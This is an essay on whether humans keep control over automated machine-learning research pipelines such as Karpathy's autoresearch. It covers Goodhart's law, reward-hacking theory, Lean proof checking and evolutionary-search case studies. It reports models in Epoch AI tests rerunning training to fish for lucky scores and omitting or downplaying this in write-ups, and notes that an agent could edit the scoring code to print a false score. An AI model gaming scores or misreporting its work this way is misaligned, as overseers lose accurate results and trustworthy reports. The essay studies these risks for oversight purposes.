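# Does Launching an Automated Research Pipeline Keep It True to Human Intent?

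## What a person decides when launching an automated research pipeline

An automated research pipeline is software that runs a series of machine-learning experiments, using each result to choose what to try next. A person starts it with an objective, some data and a budget of time or computing power. The pipeline then makes the choices a researcher would otherwise make, such as which model to train, which settings to use, and which results to build on or drop. A long run can contain thousands of these choices, and the person may look at only a handful. How much control the launch gives the person over the results therefore depends on what they decide at the start and what they leave to the pipeline.

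### Three kinds of pipeline

The oldest kind is AutoML (automated machine learning), software that chooses models, features and settings for a machine-learning task. The person lists the options and the software searches among them. First Break AI's *Autoresearch* (2026), an online tutorial, gives a toy case with three learning rates (how strongly each training step adjusts the model), three batch sizes (how much data goes into each adjustment) and three depths (how many layers the model has). The 27 possible combinations form the search space, and the pipeline cannot produce a candidate outside it, however good.

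Neural architecture search (NAS) applies the same idea to the structure of a neural network. People supply building blocks and rules for joining them, and the search assembles and tests networks. A few rules can generate more networks than anyone could list, so the person who wrote the rules may never have seen anything like the design the search selects.

In an agentic research loop, a language-model agent repeatedly proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. Because the agent edits code instead of choosing from a preset list of options, its search space is roughly whatever it can write in the files it is allowed to edit. These loops overlap with other kinds of automated pipeline. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designs network architectures,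 which is the traditional task of neural architecture search (NAS). In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), the network's design and the scoring code are fixed, so the loop comes close to ordinary tuning of training settings, except that nobody has to list the agent's options in advance.

A person launching an automated research pipeline decides six things: the objective, the data, the search space, the evaluator (the code that scores a finished candidate), the budget and the stopping rule. Some of these look routine. In AlphaEvolve, a Google service that repeatedly rewrites a program to try to improve its score, the budget and stopping rule are a few fields in a form. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists default limits of 100 candidate programs and 24 hours, with maximums of 100,000 programs and seven days.

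The search space deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. AlphaEvolve users put markers around the part of the program that the search may rewrite, and Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* warns that moving those markers "shifts the entire optimization objective." A person can therefore change what the search optimizes without editing the line that states the goal.

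### Autoresearch, a loop small enough to see whole

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a pipeline that gives an agent the training code for a small language model and lets it experiment overnight on one graphics processor (GPU). Only three of its files matter. The agent may not change `prepare.py`, which holds the data preparation, some fixed constants and the evaluator. It may change anything in `train.py`, which holds the model and its training procedure. The human writes and revises `program.md`, which contains instructions in plain English.

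In each round, the agent reads the instructions and the current code, chooses a change, writes it into `train.py` and starts training. Training stops after five minutes and the script prints a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent saves the change to the project's version history and the next experiment builds on it. Otherwise, the agent restores the old code and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

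The score is validation bits per byte, `val_bpb`, and lower is better. It measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on:

val_bpb = (sum of −ln p over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If a token covers four bytes of text and the model gave it a probability of 1/16, the score is four bits over four bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the same text were split into two tokens of two bytes, each with probability 1/4, the score would still be 1 bit per byte. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair between models that split text differently.

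In a run that the website Garry's List reproduced from Karpathy's repository, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements. It halved the batch size, lengthened the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, shortened the span of earlier text that some layers use, and adjusted several learning rates. A code walk-through titled *karpathy/autoresearch* calls this "a glorified hyperparameter tuning run" (hyperparameters are settings like those in the AutoML example), though it acknowledges that the whole architecture can in principle be changed.

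On such a night, nobody approves an experiment before it runs. Each change is measured only once, and nobody asks whether a failed idea deserved a second try or whether a small gain came from a better recipe or a lucky run. The agent also decides some things that the score does not settle, such as whether a crash is a simple bug to fix or a reason to give up on the idea. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, it also decides whether a tiny improvement is worth the ugly code that comes with it. The same guide quotes the instruction in `program.md` never to stop and ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep."

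The ban on touching the evaluator is only a written instruction. *karpathy/autoresearch* points out that `train.py` itself enforces the five-minute limit, calls the evaluator and prints the score, and that the agent can freely edit `train.py`. No technical barrier stops the agent from removing the time limit or tampering with the evaluation. The walk-through concludes that the written prompt was enough for this setup with Claude, which may well be right for a toy experiment with a five-minute limit.

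Others who built similar loops chose stricter controls. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measures every score outside the code that agents can edit, so an agent cannot simply print a better number or report a false running time. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares two commercial coding agents on recordings of Quran recitation, makes the scoring code and instructions read-only and records a digital fingerprint of the data and evaluator before any run.

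| Loop | Score | Open to the agent | Protection of the evaluator | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Bits per byte on validation text | All of `train.py` | Written instruction | When a person interrupts |
| *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* | Overlap between predicted and true panel areas on 256 images | Training program, but not the network's architecture | Agent cannot edit it | 24 experiments, with an hour of training each |
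| *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* | Fixed scorecard | Its own solution file and helper files | Read-only files | 30 experiments, one hour, or about 15 experiments without a gain |

### Intent, specification and three ways to lose the first

Intent is what the person who launches the pipeline wants from it, including conditions they never wrote down. The pipeline receives only the specification, which consists of the objective, data, search space, rules, budget and stopping rule.

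A specification gap is a difference, already present at launch, between what a person wants and what they ask for. For example, halving the batch size let the model make more updates in five minutes, which improved the score. That is the right result for someone who wants the best model that GPU can produce in five minutes, which Karpathy explicitly says is the loop's goal. But someone who wants training methods for a large model that runs for weeks has asked for the wrong thing, because the five-minute score is then a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the intended result. Karpathy also has this larger aim. Fortune (2026) quotes his plan to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales." Testing at larger scale is a sensible fix, but someone has to arrange it outside the loop.

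The validation text raises a similar problem. A held-out test checks a search's result on data or tasks the search didn't use. Autoresearch judges every experiment on the same validation text, so by morning that text can no longer serve as an independent check on the winner.

Specification drift happens after launch, when some stage of the run pursues something other than what the person specified. It can happen even when the specification is perfect. In instruction drift, the agent stops following its instructions. For example, an agent told to change only `train.py` installs a new software package in the seventh hour. Implementation drift is harder to spot. For example, an agent tries to test a new attention pattern but writes code that still uses the old one, then attributes the resulting score to the new pattern.

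Reward hacking means raising a score without producing the result it was meant to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a clear case from tests by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Both got stuck and began to rerun nearly identical training, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (here, saved copies of the model). It mentioned them in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The difference hardly matters to the person who launched the run, because the score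 rose without any improvement in the method.

Clearer writing at launch can close a specification gap, but it does little about an agent that has read the rule and breaks it. People who write prompts for these loops seem to know they need to address both problems. The prompt in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a loop that searches for easily interpreted models, includes instructions for the agent to keep going until someone stops it and not to memorize and recite the answers to the tests used to score it.

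### Is the result the human's because the human chose the goal?

There is a straightforward argument that people remain in control despite all this. A person chose the goal and can end the run at any time, so the result is theirs, much as a professor answers for a laboratory whose daily experiments they never watch. Autoresearch supports this argument better than most pipelines would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the design's success to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, which is whether the loss fell. Karpathy confined the agent to one file partly so that people could review its changes, and the version history lets them undo any they dislike. Automated searches have often surprised the people who ran them, but that is not an objection in itself, because much of the reason to search is to find what nobody thought of.

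A more demanding standard comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) accept part of the case above. They think a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, with machinery in between, so Karpathy being asleep does not by itself mean he lacks control. But they argue that being present or having caused the outcome is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for control.

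The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently to match if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error, but someone later found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

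The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must meet both requirements. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody is in control of a weapon because its programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

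They write about moral reasons, and a five-minute training run raises few of those. Applying their test here means also counting practical reasons, such as wanting a method that still works on larger models. This stretches their account, but not very far, since they say it covers machine-learning systems generally and that which reasons are relevant depends on the setting.

Autoresearch gets a mixed result on tracking. Suppose two people launch it with identical files. One wants the best model her GPU can train in five minutes, and the other wants ideas for training a much larger one. Nothing in the run reflects this difference. The loop tracks her reasons and helps him only where his happen to coincide with hers. The agent can act on reasons that a person writes down, such as the preference in `program.md` for simple code over tiny gains. The loop can also fail to track the facts. If the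 validation text were unlike the text the model will eventually be used on, the loop would keep improving the score, much as the classifier kept finding snow.

A person can stop the run, but this connects the pipeline to their reasons only when they notice a reason to stop, and the instructions tell the agent not to ask whether to stop. Researchers have proposed checkpoints (some call them human gates) where the pipeline waits until a person approves, changes or ends the work, but Autoresearch has none.

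Whether a run meets the tracing condition depends on who launches it. Karpathy easily meets it when he runs his own loop, because he wrote the evaluator and can read fifteen changes to a file of about 630 lines in a morning. A stranger who downloads the code is in a weaker position. First Break AI tells readers of its tutorial that the agent "cannot game the evaluation," but the code doesn't guarantee this. A user who believes the tutorial accepts responsibility for the run but overestimates its safeguards, while the person who knows the code best isn't involved. Responsibility and understanding are split here as they were between the commanders and the programmers, though much less is at stake.

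A person's understanding of a run also depends on records, many of which the agent writes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a single log holds the motivation, exact change and result of every experiment. It is both the agent's memory and the researchers' main object of study. This is far better than having no log, but a person who relies on it knows the run largely through the agent's own account, and the write-ups that Owen and Bye examined were misleading enough that people had to check every result.

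### How far delegation goes in late 2026

Autoresearch is a hobby-scale example of something AI companies now do seriously. In its *Technical primer* of November 30, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, reports that agents at these companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI building better AI with no human intervention.

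The human share of the work is shrinking quickly by at least one measure. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, cites a figure from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. High-level supervision still leaves people the two tasks that AISI assigns to them, setting priorities and judging results. Karpathy expects even those to become optional. Fortune quotes him describing to his followers a future in which swarms of agents do the tuning and "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges."

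## Theory: how search can pull a result away from what was wanted

A search can mislead the person who launched it even when the code is correct and the agent follows every instruction. One reason is that a pipeline keeps whatever scores best, and the best score in a large group is usually due in part to luck.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 equally accurate image classifiers, each right 90% of the time on the images the user cares about. The pipeline scores them all on the same sample of 2,000 images and reports the one with the highest score.

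Any one classifier's score will differ a little from 90% by chance. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points.

A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 1,000 scores is almost certain to be too high. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore appears about 2.2 points better than it is, scoring 92.2% on the test but getting only 90% of new images right. With 10 candidates, the highest score lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and the overstatement is about 1.0 point. Testing 100 times as many candidates only about doubles the overstatement, but many research teams would be pleased with a two-point gain, even though here it reflects no real improvement.

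In practice the errors are not independent, because every candidate is tested on the same images and most candidates get a blurry one wrong. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls from 2.2 points to about 1.5 at ρ = 0.5, and to about 0.7 at ρ = 0.9. Agents that make small edits to one file, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, probably produce candidates with strongly correlated errors, so the 2.2-point figure, which assumes independence, is too high for them.

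The error that the candidates share remains, though. If the 2,000 images happen to be easy, every candidate looks better than it is, and comparing the candidates won't reveal this. At ρ = 0.9, the shared error is typically about 0.64 points in either direction.

Scoring the winner once on 2,000 fresh images removes the selection bias. The new score is right on average, with the usual error of 0.67 points. This works only if the search never uses those images.

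Searching still helps when the scores are noisy. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points, the same as the noise. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will then appear about 3.1 points better than the average candidate, and about half of that lead will be real. The person gets a better classifier than they would by picking at random, but overestimates how good it is.

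### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Selection on noise is the mildest case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, restates their list, as does *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

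In the regressional form, the proxy metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting the top score also selects for the difference between them. The 1,000 classifiers are an example. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to correct, because a person who knows how noisy the score is can discount it with ordinary statistics. They also need to know how many attempts produced it. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, so readers didn't have the number of attempts they needed to discount the result.

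The extremal form occurs when the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Suppose that among ordinary networks, those that learn fastest in five minutes also tend to be best after a week. A search that optimizes hard for the five-minute score may settle on a tiny network that learns nearly everything it ever will in those five minutes. The correlation held among ordinary networks but had not been observed for networks like this one. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up, so a small trial search can look fine. How often short scores mislead neural architecture search is an empirical question.

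In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. To save computing time, a search may score candidates with a predictor trained on past networks instead of training each candidate. If the deep networks among them did well mainly because their builders also had cleaner data, the predictor will score deeper networks higher, and the search will add layers that don't improve accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies selection on a learned score, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the learned score may come to increase with length, and selecting on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

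In the adversarial form, something actively manipulates the proxy. An agent that can edit autoresearch's `train.py` could make it print a lower score without improving the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not cover this form because the models in its experiments were too weak to game the score, and it warns that its results might break down once models can. The reruns by both models in Epoch AI's tests show that this warning now applies.

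The harm from extra searching depends on how wrong the proxy can be in rare cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one holds depends on the tails of the gap between proxy and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are.

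In the classifier example, bell-curve noise has thin tails, so an error of ten points practically never happens. But suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a bug that lets it read the answers, so that it scores 100% but is useless on new images. A search over 10 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one with the bug, while a search over 1,000 has a 63% chance, and the pipeline will select it every time it appears. Here more search makes the expected result worse, and the standard-error calculation does not account for this.

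### When a proxy cannot be hacked

It would be useful to have a proxy that we could raise without ever doing harm, even if raising it did not always help. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) ask when such a proxy exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each situation. They call a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

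Their main result is that, when every stochastic policy is allowed (any policy that may choose at random, with any odds), an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. A constant reward rates every policy the same, so a constant proxy is useless for choosing between policies, and a constant true reward means that no policy is better than another. The result is limited to imperfect proxies because a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is always unhackable.

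A small example shows why random choice makes such a difference. Say a pipeline can deliver model A, B or C, with these values:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 9 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C on a coin toss | 5 | 5 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the three fixed choices in the same order, so switching between fixed choices never raises one while lowering the other. But switching from the coin toss to "always B" raises the proxy from 5 to 9 and cuts the true reward from 5 to 1. This can happen because the proxy is wrong about how much better one choice is than another, which matters once a policy can mix choices.

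The general argument is similar. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Stochastic policies allow small adjustments to those frequencies in every direction, so unless the sums for two reward functions always rise and fall together, some adjustment will raise one and lower the other.

The result is weaker for smaller sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for any finite set of policies, and for deterministic policies (which never choose at random). An AutoML run over 27 listed combinations is closer to this case than a language-model agent whose every step is a random draw. This gives limited support for small search spaces, because the theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists for the 27 combinations, but the person launching the run can't tell from the theorem whether validation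 accuracy is such a proxy.

A hackable proxy is one for which a harmful improvement exists, but a given search may not find it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

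The proxy in the table is fine by that definition. If current practice is to pick one of the three at random, the two rewards correlate, and maximizing the proxy leads to A, the best model by either measure. This definition seems more natural for someone launching a pipeline, who mostly wants to know whether they will end up better off than before. But it concerns the maximum, and real searches stop when the budget runs out. A search that finds B and never reaches A leaves its user with a true reward of 1, compared with an average of 3.7 from picking at random. The stricter definition therefore still identifies a real risk.

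### Small losses over many stages

So far the pipeline has made one kind of choice, picking a winner. A research agent also reads the request, chooses data, proposes an idea, writes the code, trains the model, scores it and writes up the result, which makes eight stages altogether. Suppose each of them keeps the person's intent with probability 0.95. The chance that intent survives all eight is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

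So a pipeline that is 95% reliable at each of eight stages goes wrong in about a third of its runs. If a check after each stage catches 60% of the errors and someone repairs them, the chance of an uncaught error at each stage falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the chance of getting through all eight stages without one rises to 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

These figures are illustrative and depend on how finely one divides the work. A run with 1,000 choices, each with a 0.999 probability of keeping the intent, would keep it throughout only 37% of the time. The figures also assume that every loss is permanent, but a later stage sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, as when a bad choice of data produces an absurd score and the agent rechecks its work.

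The multiplication is exact if 0.95 is the chance that a stage keeps the intent given that all earlier stages did. If 0.95 is only each stage's average success rate, the multiplication is valid only when failures at different stages are independent. Without independence, the chance of getting through all eight stages could be anywhere from 0.60, if no run has more than one failure, to 0.95, if the same runs fail at every stage. The figure of 0.66, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range.

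Failures probably cluster. An agent that misreads the request is likely to choose the wrong data, write the wrong code and describe the result in the wrong terms. Suppose one run in ten begins with a misreading and then keeps the intent at each stage with probability 0.59, while the other nine keep it with probability 0.99. The average for each stage is still 0.95, but 83% of runs now keep the intent through every stage. More than half of the failures happen in the misread runs, so asking once at the start whether the agent has understood the request could prevent most of them. If failures were independent, there would be no such reason to favor one stage over another, so where to direct limited human attention depends heavily on whether failures cluster.

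### Checkers that share a blind spot

The 60% figure for the checks depends on a similar assumption. If each check has a 60% chance of catching any given error, whatever its kind, then a second check that fails independently of the first will catch 60% of what the first missed, raising the chance of a good run from 0.85 to 0.94. But if the check catches every error of a familiar kind, which make up 60% of the total, and none of the others, the chance is still 0.85 with one check, and adding more checks that miss the same errors doesn't raise it.

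When the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, it may well share that model's misunderstandings. If the model misread the request because of something in its training, the copy may misread it in the same way and approve the result. A copy can still catch slips, since a model that makes a coding error on one attempt may notice it on the next. Testing such a checker with planted slips will therefore give an encouraging catch rate that does not carry over to misunderstandings.

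Mathematical proof checkers offer a well-documented example, because people can later establish exactly what each one missed. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel is the small core program that accepts or rejects them. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after receiving the bug report.

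The false proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. Nanoda inspected the spot that the kernel skipped, but the week-old version that Kumar's repository passed had an unrelated bug. A third program, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part from the original, so it provided no extra check against this error.

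De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that an independent checker still works as long as users keep it up to date, since the false proof needed two different bugs. There is good support for this, because when a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system to look for more mistakes in the kernel, the independent checker nanoda caught every one it found. Still, the Collatz proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept exactly where the kernel never inspected. An accidental error would almost never get past both checkers, but a search can keep trying until both accept its proof. Checkers whose failings look independent for ordinary mistakes may therefore give much less protection against an optimizer.

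### Where launching is enough

Even so, for some tasks a person can launch a pipeline, ignore everything it does, and trust the result. This requires that the person can write down exactly what they want and that a machine can check exactly whether they got it.

The best example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with n, at a rate of 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero.

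OpenAI's AI disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any such cn. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is, apart from a much smaller factor, 2 to the power of

O(n × log log n ÷ √log n),

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of." The fraction that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c can survive. OpenAI published a proof in Lean alongside its paper.

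Anthropic released its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers later improved the presentation.

Nobody needed to supervise those 14 million tokens, because none of the mechanisms above could affect the outcome. Lean's check has no sampling noise, so a thousand failed attempts don't make the next one look better than it is. Errors along the way don't compound, because Lean checks the whole final proof, however the model arrived at it. And if the person wanted a proof of that statement, there is no gap between proxy and goal for the search to exploit.

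Lean's reference manual describes a procedure in which the person's only part is to write the theorem statement at the start, in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no harm, has the kernel check it, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one the person wrote. By the standard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this does well on tracking, since a different statement would have required a different proof. For work of this kind, launching the run does control the result, and people don't need to watch every stage.

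### What a proof checker leaves to people

The condition about the statement matters a lot because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement is the one anyone had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out the word "positive." Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the written statement is false.

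That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the one intended is more dangerous because it can be proved. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included 290 theorems with Lean code, and according to Xena the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, so this is not deception, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would be misled.

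The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis stayed close to what was wanted. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, with log log n squared in the exponent. Szeider read the Lean statement the day after the announcement and found, as described in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly states the intended result for the weaker bound. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

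Anthropic's case shows how the human part of checking can be lost. According to the company's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. Lean's kernel protects the proof from any blind spot those models share, but it doesn't protect the comparison. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it, which is the right remedy.

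It won't always be available. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the groups.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that software cannot fully take over this work. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This result is about all possible texts, and a competent person can still read one short statement and ask its author what they meant. They also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version, and found that the two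 do not correspond. A reader who wants only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right, but one who wants to learn from the written argument cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

People also supply the reason for wanting the theorem. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This hardly matters to a theorist, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as n grows without limit. But someone who launched the same search hoping to solve scheduling problems faster would have received a result they couldn't use, even though the proof was correct and proved exactly what they specified.

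Most machine-learning research lacks even the exact check available for a program that sorts a list, because nobody has formally stated what it means for a training method to "still help on a model a thousand times larger." The pipeline therefore has to rely on a score from a sample, and the arithmetic of noisy selection applies again.

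## Case reports: surprising results from evolutionary and program search

People ran automated searches against imperfect scores for decades before language models could write code. Many used evolutionary search, in which a program copies candidate designs, changes the copies at random, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. The results often surprised the researchers, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories.

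A surprising result can still be good. A result is unforeseen if the person who launched the search did not expect it, and unwanted if that person would not endorse it after seeing it and learning how it works.

### Meeting the formula and missing the aim

In 1994 Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, that could move across land. His fitness function rewarded average ground speed over a ten-second lifetime. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Sims then gave each creature time to settle before measuring its speed.

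Peter Krcah, who built on this work, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first rewarded the maximum height of a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. Watching them revealed that each had a heavy head on a long pole, and as it toppled, the foot of the pole swung high into the air without the creature jumping.

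Lehman and colleagues warn against blaming careless formulas for these results, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. Krcah's second formula supports this warning, since he wrote it specifically to close the loophole in the first.

Their collection also describes how people noticed that something was wrong:

| What people wanted | What the search rewarded | What came out | How people noticed |
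|---|---|---|---|
| A repaired computer program | Output close to the correct answers, stored in text files | A candidate that deleted the answer files, which gave it and its peers perfect scores | Many perfect scores appeared at once, and the programs were plainly still broken |
| Software that brakes a landing aircraft smoothly | Low force on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the simulator's number overflowed and it recorded zero | Near-perfect solutions arrived almost immediately on a hard problem |
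| A map of underground rock, inferred from echoes | A standard geological measure of how well the waves align | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert looked at the map |
| Neural networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ignored the food and alternated between eating and refusing, because food and poison always alternated | The best networks had almost no connections |

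The scores in these cases looked good. The researchers caught the problem because they knew the subject well enough to find the result odd, and then examined what the search had produced.

A search can also get around a check meant to constrain it. Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves), wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates later rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the survivors were organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their replication, so an organism that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.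 He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line as the experiment ran.

Ofria and most of the others eventually got the experiments they wanted, but only by inspecting the results, changing the specification and launching again. Even this process can fail, as it did for a group of physicists who used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

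### Surprises that people welcomed

Other searches in the collection did what people wanted in ways they had thought impossible. Antoine Cully and his coworkers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used a simulator to search for as many different gaits as possible. They rewarded the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

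Laura Grabowski and her coworkers rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalized them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to step past the end. One organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped at the end. Grabowski's team was studying how complex behavior evolves, so the counter was an elegant result for them. It might disappoint someone who wanted organisms that could follow any trail, because a fixed count suits a trail of fixed length.

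Sometimes a welcome result looks like an exploit at first. Babak Hodjat tested a search platform on the multiplexer problem, where a program must learn which of several input signals to pass on. The solutions seemed to have too few rules to work, so his team suspected a bug in the scoring. They ran one solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

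Hodjat's tiny program and the aircraft brakes that worked too soon both raised suspicion because they were too good. Discarding every such result would mean losing some of the best ones. Hodjat could determine whether his program was correct because his problem had a limited number of inputs, which is rarely true of a machine-learning method.

### The radio, and why the purpose matters

The best-known case from evolved hardware comes from Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25 kHz. It could use ten transistors but none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer wired up each candidate with programmable switches and measured the real circuit. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

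fitness = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

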